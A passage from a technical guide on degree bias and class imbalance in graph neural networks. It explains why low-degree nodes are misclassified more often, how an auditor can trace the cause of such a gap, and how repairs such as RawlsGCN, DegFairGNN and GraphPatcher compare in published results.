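The first few neighbours lower the limit most. For a node with one neighbour, adding three more lowers it by about 0.10, and adding another 21 lowers it by only 0.03 more. The limit never falls below 0.20, because the 1 in the brackets comes from the node's own features, which vary equally at every degree. For the same reason, residual connections, which carry a node's own representation or features forward from layer to layer, reduce the difference between high-degree and low-degree nodes.

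These numbers are upper limits on the error, and the table assumes equal prediction homogeneity across degrees. A limit of 0.33 doesn't mean that the model misclassifies a third of degree-1 nodes, and a higher limit doesn't prove a higher error rate, since both groups could be far below their limits. Subramonian and colleagues describe their result as a proof that high-degree test nodes tend to be misclassified less often, which is slightly stronger than what the inequalities establish. The evidence that real errors follow the same order as the limits comes from their experiments.

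A node's degree doesn't fully determine how varied its neighbourhood is. Suppose two people have four friends each. The first belongs to a closed group of five who are all friends with each other and nobody else. The second person's friends each have 50 other friends, with no overlap. For a two-layer GNN, the inverse collision probability is about 0.69 for the first person and 0.80 for the second, whose representation draws on about 200 more people. Subramonian and colleagues found that degree and inverse collision probability generally rise together in real graphs, and they regard inverse collision probability as the more fundamental quantity.

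Prediction homogeneity can easily outweigh this variety. A node with 25 connections whose neighbours come from a mixture of classes, so that $\beta^2/M$ is only 2, has a limit of 0.51, well above the 0.33 for the degree-1 node in the table. Homophily tends to make $\beta$ more strongly negative, since neighbours of the right class usually point to the right class. Labelled neighbours tend to do the same, because the model has already learned to classify them correctly, often by a wide margin. This gives some support to Tang's explanation about labels, as one cause among several.

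### What the graph filter does

Subramonian and colleagues checked the theory on eight graphs: two citation networks, two co-author networks, two networks of products that people buy together and two Wikipedia networks. They set aside 1,000 random nodes in each graph for testing and 500 for choosing which version of the trained model to keep. They trained three-layer GNNs on the remaining nodes, using averaging, symmetric scaling or learned attention weights, and trained each type ten times with different random seeds. Unlike the GNNs in the theory, these included non-linear functions.

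The CiteSeer plots show the 100 nodes with the lowest degrees and the 100 with the highest. With averaging, the representations of the two groups had similar centres, but those of low-degree nodes were more scattered, as in the example of Ana and Ben. Training can't remove this difference, because it comes from how many messages each node averages.

Symmetric scaling made the low-degree representations less scattered, or about equally scattered, but put them closer to the boundary between classes. A shorter distance to the boundary does no harm if the scatter shrinks by the same proportion, so it doesn't explain the gap by itself. Ana's message shrinks in this way, so her $R$ is still 1 and Ben's is still 4. Under either filter, Ana has information from only one friend. In the general theorem for symmetric scaling, the square root of the node's own degree likewise cancels out of $R$, which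 leaves versions of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that give less weight to high-degree neighbours.

The scale does matter during training. For the simplified GNN with symmetric scaling, one step of gradient descent can change the loss on node $i$ by at most

$$\sqrt{d_i}\;\sqrt{2}\,\eta\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert\sum_{l=0}^{L}\lVert\tilde\chi_i^{(l)}\rVert$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\epsilon$ contains the current prediction errors on the labelled nodes used in that step, and $\tilde\chi_i^{(l)}$ measures how similar the features around node $i$ are to those around these labelled nodes. If everything else is equal, a degree-25 node has a limit five times as high as a degree-1 node. The corresponding limit for averaging has no $\sqrt{d_i}$ in it, although low-degree nodes can still learn more slowly because their neighbourhoods overlap less with those of the labelled nodes.

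The CiteSeer plots are consistent with this. With averaging and attention, the training losses of the two groups overlapped for about the first 20 passes through the data. With symmetric scaling, the loss on high-degree nodes fell faster. This could matter a great deal on a very large graph, where engineers may be able to run only a few passes.

Slow training probably isn't the main cause of the gap, though. With enough passes, all three kinds of GNN reached the highest training accuracy that their design allows, but high-degree test nodes still had lower losses in the six homophilic graphs. Training accuracy has a limit because a GNN can't separate two nodes whose features and neighbourhoods look identical at every step of message passing. Subramonian and colleagues calculated this limit by grouping such nodes and giving each group its most common class, and it was often close to 100%. The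 GNNs could therefore fit their low-degree training nodes, which weakens another explanation from the survey, that GNNs give nodes of different degrees the same representation.

Overall, the analysis supports the most popular explanation, that low-degree nodes have neighbourhoods with too little information. It also supports the explanations based on nearby labels, tighter clusters, and the greater influence of high-degree nodes on training, at least in its early stages. It counts against the explanation that deep GNNs cause the gap, since the gap appeared with only three layers.

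Some of this depends on assumptions that may fail in practice. The theory covers simplified GNNs and node classification, and the experiments only cover test nodes that were already in the graph during training. Predicting new links raises separate problems, such as a preference for popular nodes. Perhaps the most important assumption for an auditor is that features depend only on a node's class. If people with few friends also post less, their features will be less informative, and a low-degree user could get a worse prediction even from a model that doesn't use friendships.

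### When the gap disappears or reverses

Papers that propose fixes still tend to present the degree gap as a general pattern. For example, *Mitigating Degree Bias Adaptively with Hard-to-Learn Nodes in Graph Contrastive Learning* (2025) says in its introduction that GNNs tend to do better on high-degree nodes. Heterophily is the best-understood exception to this pattern.

High-degree nodes had no clear advantage in chameleon and squirrel, two Wikipedia networks in which nodes are pages, edges are hyperlinks, and the task is to predict a page's traffic. Popular and obscure pages link to each other, so extra neighbours often come from other classes. Subramonian and colleagues explain that these mixed neighbours bring prediction homogeneity close to zero, which cancels the benefit of having more of them. With the averaging filter, the loss on high-degree pages also didn't fall faster during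 training than the loss on low-degree pages. Subramonian and colleagues also cite a benchmark of other GNNs in which high-degree nodes did worse under heterophily.

Heterophily doesn't always have this effect. On a marketplace where buyers connect only to sellers, a GNN with separate weights for neighbours can learn that nodes with seller neighbours are buyers. More neighbours would then help, as they do under homophily. The damage comes from neighbours whose classes are poor predictors of the node's own class.

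The broadest recent comparison is from Guo and colleagues, who tested twelve methods on eight graphs without any fairness repair. The methods range from older ones that use only the connections, such as DeepWalk and Node2vec, to GNNs such as GAT and models that learn from several graphs before adapting to a new one, such as GIT. A positive gap again means that the top fifth of test nodes by degree did better than the bottom fifth, on average over five seeds:

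| Graph | GAT, high-degree | GAT, low-degree | GAT, gap | GIT, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.8% | 76.1% | +5.7 | +5.0 |
| CiteSeer | 77.5% | 64.3% | +13.3 | +12.9 |
| Pubmed | 80.5% | 76.4% | +4.1 | +5.2 |
| WikiCS | 84.2% | 73.2% | +11.0 | +12.5 |
| Elec-Computers | 85.8% | 64.3% | +21.5 | +20.3 |
| ElePhoto | 80.1% | 75.3% | +4.8 | +2.3 |
| AmazonRatings | 39.6% | 45.7% | −6.1 | −8.1 |
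| Tolokers | 72.1% | 83.4% | −11.3 | −11.0 |

The gap depends far more on the graph than on which of these two methods is used. Elec-Computers and ElePhoto are both graphs of electronics products, yet the gap is more than four times as large on Elec-Computers. DeepWalk, which doesn't use the product descriptions, also has a gap of 21 points on Elec-Computers. Because such different methods have nearly the same gap, the graph is a more likely cause than any particular filter. High-degree products may, for example, belong to categories that are easier to recognise.

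The method does affect the gap on some graphs. On Pubmed, DeepWalk and Node2vec both have gaps of nearly 16 points, compared with 4 for GAT. A paper with one citation still has its own text, which GAT can use and DeepWalk can't. BGRL's gap on Pubmed is −0.3, with a standard deviation of 2.1 between seeds, so it isn't detectable.

All twelve methods do better on low-degree nodes in AmazonRatings and Tolokers. These results are in the appendix, so readers who look only at the four graphs plotted in the main text could easily miss them. Heterophily is a plausible cause, since researchers often use both graphs as test cases for it. In AmazonRatings, products bought together need not have similar ratings. The gap there is close to zero for DeepWalk and Node2vec but lies between −4 and −10 points for the three standard GNNs, GIT and several other methods that use product descriptions.

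In Tolokers, where the methods predict which workers the platform banned, the gap probably has a simpler cause. GraphMAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden features, was right about 72.13% of high-degree workers and 83.49% of low-degree workers, with no variation between the five seeds. GFT, a very different method, had the same two averages. Most likely, both methods labelled every worker "not banned". If so, their accuracy is just the share of workers in each group whom the platform didn't ban, and the gap of −11.4 points arises because it banned about 28% of high-degree workers and 17% of low-degree ones. GAT's gap on this graph is almost identical, but its more pressing problem is that it finds hardly any banned workers. An auditor would be wrong to take the gap as evidence that GAT is unfair to well-connected workers.

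### Tracing the cause of a gap

The best first step is to plot test loss and accuracy against degree. Separate plots for each class are also useful, because classes are often distributed unevenly across degrees. In the CiteSeer experiments, for example, low-degree papers were concentrated in a few topics. It also helps to calculate the score in each degree group of a model that always predicts the most common class. This baseline would make the Tolokers problem immediately obvious.

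A useful first step, before examining the edges, is to train a model on node features alone. If this model has a similar gap, message passing probably isn't the main cause. Low-degree nodes may instead have poorer features or belong to harder classes, in which case changing the graph filter is unlikely to help much.

If the gap appears only when the model uses the edges, the next step is to check the neighbours' classes. For each node with a known class, the auditor can calculate the share of its neighbours in the same class, then compare the averages across degree groups. If neighbours match 80% of the time for both low-degree and high-degree accounts, homophily doesn't explain the gap, and the number of neighbours becomes the most likely cause. If they match 60% of the time for low-degree accounts and 85% for high-degree ones, adding edges carelessly could make things worse. In a strongly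 heterophilic graph, it is more useful to compare the full mix of neighbouring classes, because neighbours can be informative without matching.

Labelled neighbours come next. The auditor can split each degree group into nodes that have a labelled neighbour and nodes that don't:

| Accounts | Share with a labelled friend | Accuracy with one | Accuracy without one | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
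| Low-degree | 5% | 85% | 70% | 70.8% |
| High-degree | 50% | 92% | 88% | 90.0% |

If half the low-degree accounts had a labelled friend and the accuracies in the table stayed the same, overall accuracy on low-degree accounts would be 77.5%. In this example, labelled friends would explain about 7 of the 19 points, and the rest must have another cause. Accounts with a labelled friend may differ in other ways, so a better test is to choose a different set of labelled accounts, retrain the model and see whether the same low-degree accounts improve when a friend gains a label.

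The auditor should also check which nodes have labels. Moderators who mostly review popular accounts will produce a training set with few low-degree nodes. Guo and colleagues studied an extreme case, training only on nodes from the top 60% by degree and testing on the bottom 20%. On arXiv, a large citation network, GFT was 17.9 points less accurate on these low-degree nodes than on nodes like those in training. On Pubmed, the gap was only 1.4 points.

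The final check measures the spread of the representations. For each class, the auditor can calculate the margin between the true class and its strongest competitor, then compare the margin's mean and standard deviation across degree groups. The squared ratio of mean to standard deviation gives only a rough estimate of $R$, because it mixes differences between nodes with the random variation in features that the theory describes.

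Suppose high-degree accounts have a mean margin of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so $R$ is 4. If low-degree accounts have the same mean and a standard deviation of 2, their $R$ is 1, and the likely problem is that they have too few neighbours to average over. If their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 1, their $R$ is 0.25. Their neighbours or their own features may be pointing to the wrong class, and the earlier checks should help to tell which. If their mean and standard deviation are both half those of high-degree accounts, $R$ is still 4. Symmetric scaling alone would have this effect, and it need not cause errors in a fully trained model. The auditor should then look at training loss by degree. If the loss on low-degree accounts was still falling when training stopped, the easiest thing to try is training for longer.

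## Reducing a degree gap

Engineers can change the graph before training, change how the model learns, or change only a trained model's input when it makes predictions. The repair should match the cause of the gap, since extra labels won't help much if the problem is misleading neighbours. Few papers on repairs report accuracy on low-degree, high-degree and all nodes before and after the repair. Most give only overall accuracy and a single number for the gap.

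### Adding edges

If a node has too few neighbours, the obvious remedy is to give it more. DegFairGT, the method in *Mitigating Degree Bias in Graph Representation Learning with Learnable Structural Augmentation*, adds edges between low-degree nodes that probably resemble each other. It sorts nodes into communities by clustering their features, then looks for candidate neighbours in the same community within a few steps. It scores each candidate pair by degree and blends the scores into the adjacency matrix $A$:

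$$B_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}, \qquad \tilde A = 0.8A + 0.2B$$

$B_{ij}$ is zero for pairs that aren't candidates. Each entry of $\tilde A$ is the probability that the new graph contains that edge. The chance of a new friendship is 20% for a candidate pair with one friend each and 0.8% for a pair with 25 friends each. Real friendships between different communities disappear 20% of the time. An account with one friend and 20 candidates who have four friends each gains two new neighbours on average, so most of its messages may come from invented friendships. A penalty during training keeps the new graph close to the original.

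The invented friendships help only if they mostly join nodes of the same class. In the earlier example, a model that sees only friends' scores is wrong about Ana 16% of the time, because she has a single genuine friend with a noisy score. Suppose the repair gives her three more friends:

| Chance that each added friend is genuine | Chance of an error about Ana |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 90% | 7% |
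| 75% | 16% |
| 60% | 27% |

If fewer than about 75% of the added edges join nodes of the same class, Ana would be better off with only her one real friend. An auditor can estimate this share from the added edges between labelled nodes.

DegFairGT's published tests are less demanding than this. They cover three citation networks, two product networks and WikiCS, where neighbours usually share a class. The training sets also contain 60% of the nodes, so even if a node has only one neighbour, that neighbour has about a 60% chance of being labelled. In a comparison of the top and bottom fifths by degree, DegFairGT had the lowest ΔSP and ΔEO on Cora, CiteSeer, Pubmed and WikiCS. On Amazon-Computers, GRADE, an earlier method that also adds edges between low-degree nodes, had the lowest ΔEO, at 11.3 points, compared with 18.3 for GAT. Graph transformers, which let nodes exchange messages beyond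 their direct neighbours, beat most of the edge-adding methods on both measures, although they weren't designed to reduce degree gaps. Changing the type of model may therefore reduce the gap as much as changing the graph.

### Balancing the graph filter

Kang and colleagues traced the degree gap to the gradients that update a GCN's weights. Let $\hat A$ be the adjacency matrix with self-connections and symmetric scaling. They proved that the gradient of the loss $J$ for one layer's weights $W$ is

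$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial W} = \sum_j s_j I_j, \qquad s_j = \sum_i \hat A_{ij}$$

where $I_j$ combines node $j$'s representation with the average error signal from its neighbourhood. Each node's contribution is therefore multiplied by $s_j$, the total of its weights in the filter. Symmetric scaling doesn't make these totals equal, and in real graphs they tend to rise with degree, so high-degree nodes have more say in how the weights change.

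The proposed remedy, RawlsGCN, replaces $\hat A$ with a doubly stochastic matrix, in which every row and every column sums to one. The Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm computes this matrix by dividing each column by its total, then each row by its total, and repeating. Kang and colleagues proved that this converges for any undirected graph with self-connections.

Suppose three accounts form a star, with a hub connected to two friends who don't know each other. Counting each account's connection to itself, the hub has three connections and each friend has two, so the hub's weight on itself is 1/3, its weight on each friend is $1/\sqrt{6}$ and each friend's weight on itself is 1/2. In the matrix of these weights, the hub's column sums to 1.150 and each friend's to 0.908. Dividing each column by its total makes the columns sum to one, but the hub's row now sums to 1.189 and each friend's to 0.906. Dividing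 each row by its total completes the first round.

| Stage | Hub's weight on itself | Friend's weight on the hub | Friend's weight on itself | Hub's column total | Friend's column total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.408 | 0.500 | 1.150 | 0.908 |
| After round 1 | 0.244 | 0.392 | 0.608 | 1.028 | 0.986 |
| After round 2 | 0.236 | 0.382 | 0.618 | 1.001 | 1.000 |

The hub's total starts at 1.27 times each friend's total and ends equal to it. If the hub had 100 friends instead of two, its total would start at about 12 times each friend's.

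Balancing also changes how much low-degree nodes draw on their neighbours. In the star with 100 friends, each friend has a weight of 0.99 on itself and 0.01 on the hub, compared with 0.50 and 0.07 under symmetric scaling. The model would then classify an account whose only friend is very popular almost entirely from the account's own profile. Whether this helps or hurts depends on how much information the profile contains. Giving every node the same total weight also doesn't guarantee equal influence, since nodes far from every labelled node still don't affect training.

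Kang and colleagues tested two versions of RawlsGCN. RawlsGCN-Graph uses the balanced matrix for everything, including predictions. RawlsGCN-Grad keeps the usual filter for predictions and uses the balanced matrix only to calculate gradients. They trained on 20 labelled nodes per class in the six homophilic graphs. The variance in the table is the variance of the average loss across degrees.

| Graph | GCN: accuracy | GCN: variance | Graph version: accuracy | Graph version: variance | Grad version: accuracy | Grad version: variance |
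|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 80.1% | 0.392 | 77.0% | 0.105 | 79.3% | 0.232 |
| CiteSeer | 68.6% | 0.353 | 69.3% | 0.196 | 68.8% | 0.283 |
| Coauthor-CS | 93.3% | 0.075 | 92.5% | 0.043 | 92.7% | 0.058 |
| Coauthor-Physics | 94.0% | 0.023 | 94.1% | 0.016 | 94.2% | 0.021 |
| Amazon-Computers | 64.8% | 0.353 | 80.2% | 0.121 | 74.2% | 0.195 |
| Amazon-Photo | 79.6% | 0.646 | 88.6% | 0.071 | 83.7% | 0.186 |
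| Chameleon (heterophilic) | 60.1% | 0.504 | 50.6% | 0.098 | 45.9% | 0.138 |

RawlsGCN-Graph reduced the variance more than RawlsGCN-Grad on every graph. The new filter therefore seems to matter more than the gradient argument that led to it. This fits the earlier finding that slow training probably isn't the main cause of the gap.

On the Amazon datasets, RawlsGCN-Graph appears to narrow the degree gap without lowering accuracy, though some of its gain may come from tuning. Kang and colleagues fitted straight lines to accuracy against degree on Amazon-Photo. The GCN's line rises from about 74% for products with one connection to 91% for products with 50, while RawlsGCN-Graph's rises from about 82% to 94%. Kang and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for their own methods but ran the plain GCN with its published settings. REDRESS, an individual-fairness method that uses the same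 kind of GCN, also reached 80.4% on Amazon-Computers.

Exact balancing may not be necessary either. Dividing each row of $\hat A$ by its total, a single step, gave better results than full balancing on Cora-ML, with an accuracy of 79.7% and a variance of 0.098. It also gave a lower variance on Coauthor-Physics and Amazon-Computers. Applying symmetric scaling a second time gave results close to those of full balancing on all six homophilic graphs.

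On Chameleon, the variance fell by four-fifths with both versions, but accuracy fell by 9.5 points with RawlsGCN-Graph and 14.2 points with RawlsGCN-Grad. Judging them by variance alone would miss this loss of accuracy.

### Degree-specific weights and extra labels

Tang and colleagues proposed SL-DSGCN to reduce the degree gap. It adds a second weight matrix to every layer, which depends on the node's degree. A small recurrent network generates these matrices in order of degree, starting from 1, so that similar degrees get related weights. All degrees above 10 share one matrix.

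SL-DSGCN also adds pseudo-labels, which are predicted labels used in training as if they were real, so that more low-degree nodes have a labelled neighbour. A simple algorithm first spreads the real labels along the edges, and the GNN trains on the result. A second network, trained only on the real labels, then predicts a label for each node and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. SL-DSGCN keeps a pseudo-label only where the two predictions agree, and gives uncertain ones less weight in the last stage of training.

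Tang and colleagues removed each part in turn and measured overall accuracy with very few labels:

| Method | Cora, 0.5% labelled | Cora, 4% labelled | CiteSeer, 0.5% labelled | CiteSeer, 4% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 35.9% | 75.7% | 34.5% | 58.7% |
| Degree-specific weights only | 36.1% | 77.0% | 37.5% | 60.2% |
| Pseudo-labels only | 52.1% | 80.2% | 52.8% | 64.0% |
| Both | 53.6% | 81.1% | 54.1% | 64.5% |

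Almost all the improvement comes from the pseudo-labels. With 0.5% of Cora labelled, about two papers per class, the full method does better than a plain GCN with twice as many labels (46.0%) but worse than one with four times as many (60.0%). The benefit shrinks as the number of real labels grows.

The degree-specific weights have performed poorly in other researchers' tests. In Kang and colleagues' comparison, a GCN with these weights and no pseudo-labels correctly classified only 30% of papers in Cora-ML, against 80% for a plain GCN. They found no public code and wrote their own version, so their implementation may account for some of the shortfall.

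In the last stage of training, SL-DSGCN multiplies each node's step size by $e^{\beta d_i}$, which works against the method's purpose by giving high-degree nodes larger steps. With the published setting of $\beta = 1$, a node of degree 10 would get steps about 8,000 times as large as a node of degree 1. The code presumably rescales the degrees.

Tang and colleagues plotted accuracy by degree for Cora and CiteSeer. The gains were largest for papers with one to five connections and shrank as the degree rose, as they should if a method is to reduce the degree gap. But more than 96% of the papers in both graphs have ten connections or fewer, so the plots provide little evidence about whether the method lowers accuracy for well-connected nodes. All three test graphs were citation networks. In a heterophilic graph, spreading labels along the edges would produce many wrong pseudo-labels.

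Contrastive learning trains a model to give similar representations to "positive" pairs of nodes and different ones to "negative" pairs. A low-degree node has few connections from which to draw such pairs. *Mitigating Degree Bias Adaptively with Hard-to-Learn Nodes in Graph Contrastive Learning* chooses pairs by label, so that a low-degree node can learn from nodes it has no link to, and gives more weight to nodes that are hard to learn. The method probably depends on having a reasonable number of labels in every class.

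### Correcting messages by degree

Liu, Nguyen and Fang (2023), in *On Generalized Degree Fairness in Graph Neural Networks*, aim at a different kind of fairness. They start from a generalised degree, which counts the walks of $r$ steps that begin at a node:

$$\deg_r(v) = [A^r\mathbf{1}]_v$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. With $r=1$ this is the ordinary degree, and with $r=2$ it is the sum of the neighbours' degrees. For a person in a closed group of five friends, $\deg_2$ is 16, because the count includes repeat visits and returns to the start. For someone whose four friends each have 50 other friends, it is 204. Liu and colleagues use this number to choose which nodes to compare in testing.

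Their method, DegFairGNN, adds a correction to the message that each node receives. It splits the nodes at the average degree and trains a separate correction function for each side, which should add information for low-degree nodes and filter it for high-degree ones. For node $v$ on side $g$, the correction is

$$C_g(v) = (\gamma_v + 1)\odot f_g(c_v) + \delta_v$$

where $c_v$ is the average representation of the nodes within $r$ steps, $f_g$ is a trained layer, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A small network calculates $\gamma_v$ and $\delta_v$ from the node's degree, so that nodes just above and just below the split get fairly similar corrections.

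An extra loss term measures the distance between the average predicted class probabilities for low-degree and high-degree training nodes. Like ΔSP, it is lowest when both groups receive the same mix of predictions, even if their true class proportions differ, so it can push the model toward wrong predictions.

Liu and colleagues chose tasks where the class is a kind of reward, such as a Wikipedia page's traffic or a paper's citations, and argue that well-connected nodes receive more of that reward than their quality deserves. This argument is about who should get good outcomes and has little to do with equal accuracy.

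| Graph | GCN: accuracy | GCN: ΔSP | GCN: ΔEO | DegFairGNN: accuracy | DegFairGNN: ΔSP | DegFairGNN: ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 62.5% | 9.7 | 36.1 | 69.9% | 5.9 | 21.6 |
| Squirrel | 47.9% | 13.4 | 27.0 | 59.2% | 9.5 | 16.4 |
| EMNLP | 78.9% | 44.6 | 34.1 | 79.9% | 12.4 | 8.5 |

Two of these graphs are heterophilic, so DegFairGNN has worked on a kind of graph that most repairs are not tested on. On EMNLP, a network of conference papers, FairGNN was the most accurate method at 86.8% but had a ΔEO of 51.6 points, so choosing between it and DegFairGNN means trading accuracy against fairness. The benefit also depends on the underlying GNN. When Liu and colleagues built DegFairGNN on GAT, accuracy on EMNLP rose from 70.4% to 81.6%, but ΔEO worsened from 8.4 to 12.3.

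The ΔEO values for Chameleon are noisy because each group has only about 91 test pages in five classes, or roughly 18 per class. If the true recall were 60% for every class in both groups, chance alone would produce an average ΔEO of about 13 points. DegFairGNN's 21.6 is still well below the GCN's 36.1, but neither number is a reliable estimate of the real gap. Liu and colleagues don't report accuracy for each degree group, so high-degree pages could have lost accuracy.

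### Adding neighbours at prediction time

*GraphPatcher* (Ju, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) leaves the trained GNN unchanged and trains a second network to invent neighbours. It makes three versions of a training node's neighbourhood by dropping each neighbour with a probability of 90%, then 60%, then 30%. Starting from the emptiest version, the network adds one invented node whose features bring the GNN's prediction close to its prediction on the next, fuller version. It repeats this until the GNN's prediction matches the one for the real neighbourhood. Because the dropping is random, each target prediction comes from ten random samples.

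At prediction time, GraphPatcher connects a few generated nodes to every node regardless of degree, so it needs no threshold. The gains levelled off at about four generated nodes.

Ju and colleagues designed the method this way because of what they saw in earlier repairs. Tail-GNN, Cold Brew and TuneUp train largely on thinned neighbourhoods, and Ju and colleagues suspect that this makes them worse on full ones. Their experiments compared the third of nodes with the lowest degree to the third with the highest, all with a two-layer GCN:

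| Graph | Method | Low-degree | High-degree | Overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 73.3% | 86.8% | 81.2% | 13.6 |
| Cora | Tail-GNN | 71.2% | 84.1% | 79.4% | 13.0 |
| Cora | GraphPatcher | 78.1% | 88.0% | 84.2% | 9.9 |
| Pubmed | GCN | 76.9% | 80.8% | 79.1% | 4.0 |
| Pubmed | GraphPatcher | 79.0% | 83.8% | 81.1% | 4.9 |
| WikiCS | GCN | 73.0% | 83.4% | 77.3% | 10.4 |
| WikiCS | Cold Brew | 74.0% | 72.0% | 73.8% | −2.0 |
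| WikiCS | GraphPatcher | 74.0% | 83.5% | 78.1% | 9.5 |
| Ogbn-arxiv | GCN | 63.2% | 80.5% | 71.7% | 17.3 |
| Ogbn-arxiv | Cold Brew | 63.0% | 70.6% | 63.6% | 7.6 |
| Ogbn-arxiv | GraphPatcher | 64.0% | 80.6% | 72.3% | 16.6 |

Cold Brew comes closest to equal accuracy between high- and low-degree nodes on WikiCS and has by far the smallest gap on Ogbn-arxiv. The gap narrows mainly because high-degree nodes lose about 10 or 11 points, while low-degree nodes gain one point on WikiCS and none on Ogbn-arxiv. Tail-GNN lowers accuracy for both groups on Cora.

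GraphPatcher improved low-degree accuracy on all nine graphs that Ju and colleagues tested, by 2.0 points on average, and high-degree accuracy fell only on CiteSeer, by 0.6 points. But it closed little of the gap. On Ogbn-arxiv, the largest graph, more than 16 points of the 17-point gap remained, and on Pubmed the gap widened because high-degree papers gained more than low-degree ones. It also improved low-degree accuracy with other GNNs, by an average of 1.1 points for GraphSAGE and 1.7 for GAT.

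The method is trained to match the GNN's own predictions on fuller neighbourhoods, so it can't correct a mistake that the GNN makes even with every neighbour present. It also assumes that a real low-degree node resembles a high-degree node with most of its neighbours removed, which may not be true of accounts that have few friends because they are new or fake.

The two heterophilic graphs had almost no accuracy gap between low-degree and high-degree nodes. The GCN's accuracy was 54.1% for both groups of pages in Chameleon, and about 27% for both groups in Actor, a network of actors. Equal accuracy is compatible with the ΔEO of 36 points that Liu and colleagues found for a GCN on Chameleon, because ΔEO compares the groups within each class. Suppose a model recognises 80% of quiet pages and 40% of busy ones when their degree is low, and the reverse when their degree is high. If quiet and busy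 pages are equally common in both groups, accuracy is 60% in each, and ΔEO is 40 points. Reducing ΔEO and reducing the accuracy gap would then be different problems.

### Choosing a repair

No ranking of these methods exists yet. The papers use different graphs, different shares of labelled nodes and different measures. DegFairGT is one of the newest, but it is not compared with RawlsGCN or GraphPatcher. Guo and colleagues recommend reporting whether a method amplifies, reduces or reverses the gap. The effect depends partly on the gap's original direction. On AmazonRatings, low-degree products already do better, so a method that favours them would widen the gap.

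Changing the filter is the experiment that takes the least compute. Row scaling and RawlsGCN-Graph each need one calculation before training and no extra weights. On Amazon-Photo, RawlsGCN-Graph trained as fast as a plain GCN, in about 12 seconds, while the version of SL-DSGCN without pseudo-labels took 45 minutes. A new filter is worth trying first on a homophilic graph, with the plain GCN tuned just as carefully for comparison. On a heterophilic graph, the Chameleon results give good reason to expect the new filter to do worse than the plain GCN.

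Pseudo-labels suit graphs that have only a few labels per class and where neighbours usually share a class. There is little reason to add the degree-specific weights as well. If moderators can label more accounts, having them label a few hundred low-degree accounts may be simpler and safer.

GraphPatcher has the best evidence of improving performance on low-degree nodes without reducing it on high-degree nodes. It is the natural choice when retraining takes a lot of compute or several teams share one model. It improves performance on low-degree nodes by about two points, but requires storing every node's neighbourhood and maintaining a second network.

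Adding edges makes sense when features are good enough to find nodes of the same class, which an engineer can check before training. DegFairGNN suits cases where people think the outcome itself should depend less on connections, such as recommending newcomers alongside established users. It is a poor fit for spam detection, where a platform wants to classify each account correctly and has no reason to flag low-degree and high-degree accounts at the same rate.

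## Testing for class imbalance and finding its cause

A spam filter that recognises 98% of genuine accounts but 57% of spam accounts has a class gap, a large difference in recall between classes. A shortage of labelled spam is the most obvious possible cause. In a graph, the gap can also arise because edges mix information from different classes before the model classifies any node, or because of where the labelled nodes are.

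### Why edges add to the damage

In a table of independent records, class imbalance affects training mainly through the loss. If 1,000 accounts are genuine, 100 are spam, and moderators label 10% of each, genuine accounts supply 100 of the 110 terms in the loss, so training mostly fits them. But adding more genuine accounts doesn't change a spam account's features.

In a graph, message passing combines the spam account's features with those of its friends. Suppose a spammer has three genuine friends and two spam friends, with the usual features of +1 for genuine accounts and −1 for spam. The friends' features average (3 − 2)/5 = +0.2, which is on the genuine side of zero. Including the spammer's own feature with equal weight brings the average to zero, which favors neither class.

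Spammers have mostly genuine friends because genuine accounts are so numerous. Suppose two accounts of the same class have a 5% chance of being friends, and two accounts of different classes a 1% chance, so both classes prefer their own kind equally strongly. The average spammer then has 5 spam friends and 10 genuine ones, while the average genuine account has 50 genuine friends and one spam friend. The typical message is +0.33 for a spammer and +0.96 for a genuine account.

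The ratio of other-class to same-class friends is 2 for spammers and 0.02 for genuine accounts, a hundredfold difference that is the square of the tenfold difference in class size. In *Class-Imbalanced Graph Learning without Class Rebalancing*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) proved this relationship for random graphs of this kind and showed that the disparity grows when a GNN draws on nodes several steps away. In Pubmed, they measured a ratio of 1.357 for a small class and 0.179 for a large one.

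To see what this costs, give every account's feature some noise, with a standard deviation of 1, and fix the number of friends at the averages above. The table shows the share of spammers missed by a rule that gets as many accounts right as possible:

| Accounts | Own feature only | Friends' average only |
|---|---|---|
| 550 genuine, 550 spam | 16% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 genuine, 100 spam | 56% | 24% |

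Information from friends helps in both rows, so the mixing is no reason to ignore the edges. It almost eliminates the errors when the classes are equal, but at 10 to 1 it leaves a quarter of the spammers undetected. Part of that loss occurs because the rule favours the large class. A different cut-off would miss only 10% of spammers but would wrongly flag 10% of genuine accounts. The rest of the loss comes from weaker evidence, which changing the cut-off cannot fix.

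### Too few labels, or labels in the wrong places

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) distinguished two kinds of imbalance in *Topology-Imbalance Learning for Semi-Supervised Node Classification*. Quantity imbalance means that classes have unequal numbers of labelled nodes. Topology imbalance means that labelled nodes are unevenly placed in the graph, which can happen even when the numbers are equal.

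Other researchers use "topology imbalance" more loosely. *IGL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for imbalanced graphs, counts differences in node degree as topology imbalance, and the survey *Class-Imbalanced Learning on Graphs* (Ma, Tian and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for an uneven distribution of structural patterns. A method said to solve topology imbalance may therefore address a different problem from Chen's.

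Chen and colleagues described two ways in which placement does harm. Influence conflict occurs near the boundary between classes, where labelled nodes of different classes affect the same unlabelled nodes. Influence insufficiency occurs far from any labelled node, because influence fades with distance. To measure conflict, they started from a random walk that leaves a node and has a chance $\alpha$ of stopping at each step:

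$$P=\alpha\left(I-(1-\alpha)A'\right)^{-1}, \qquad T_v=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{v,:}}\left[\sum_{j\neq y_v}\frac{1}{|C_j|}\sum_{i\in C_j}P_{i,x}\right]$$

$A'$ is the symmetrically scaled adjacency matrix, and $P_{v,x}$ is roughly the chance that a walk from $v$ stops at $x$. $C_j$ is the set of labelled nodes in class $j$, and $y_v$ is the class of $v$. The score $T_v$, called Totoro, is high when walks from the labelled node $v$ often stop at the same nodes as walks from labelled nodes in other classes. Dividing by $|C_j|$ keeps a class with many labels from dominating the score.

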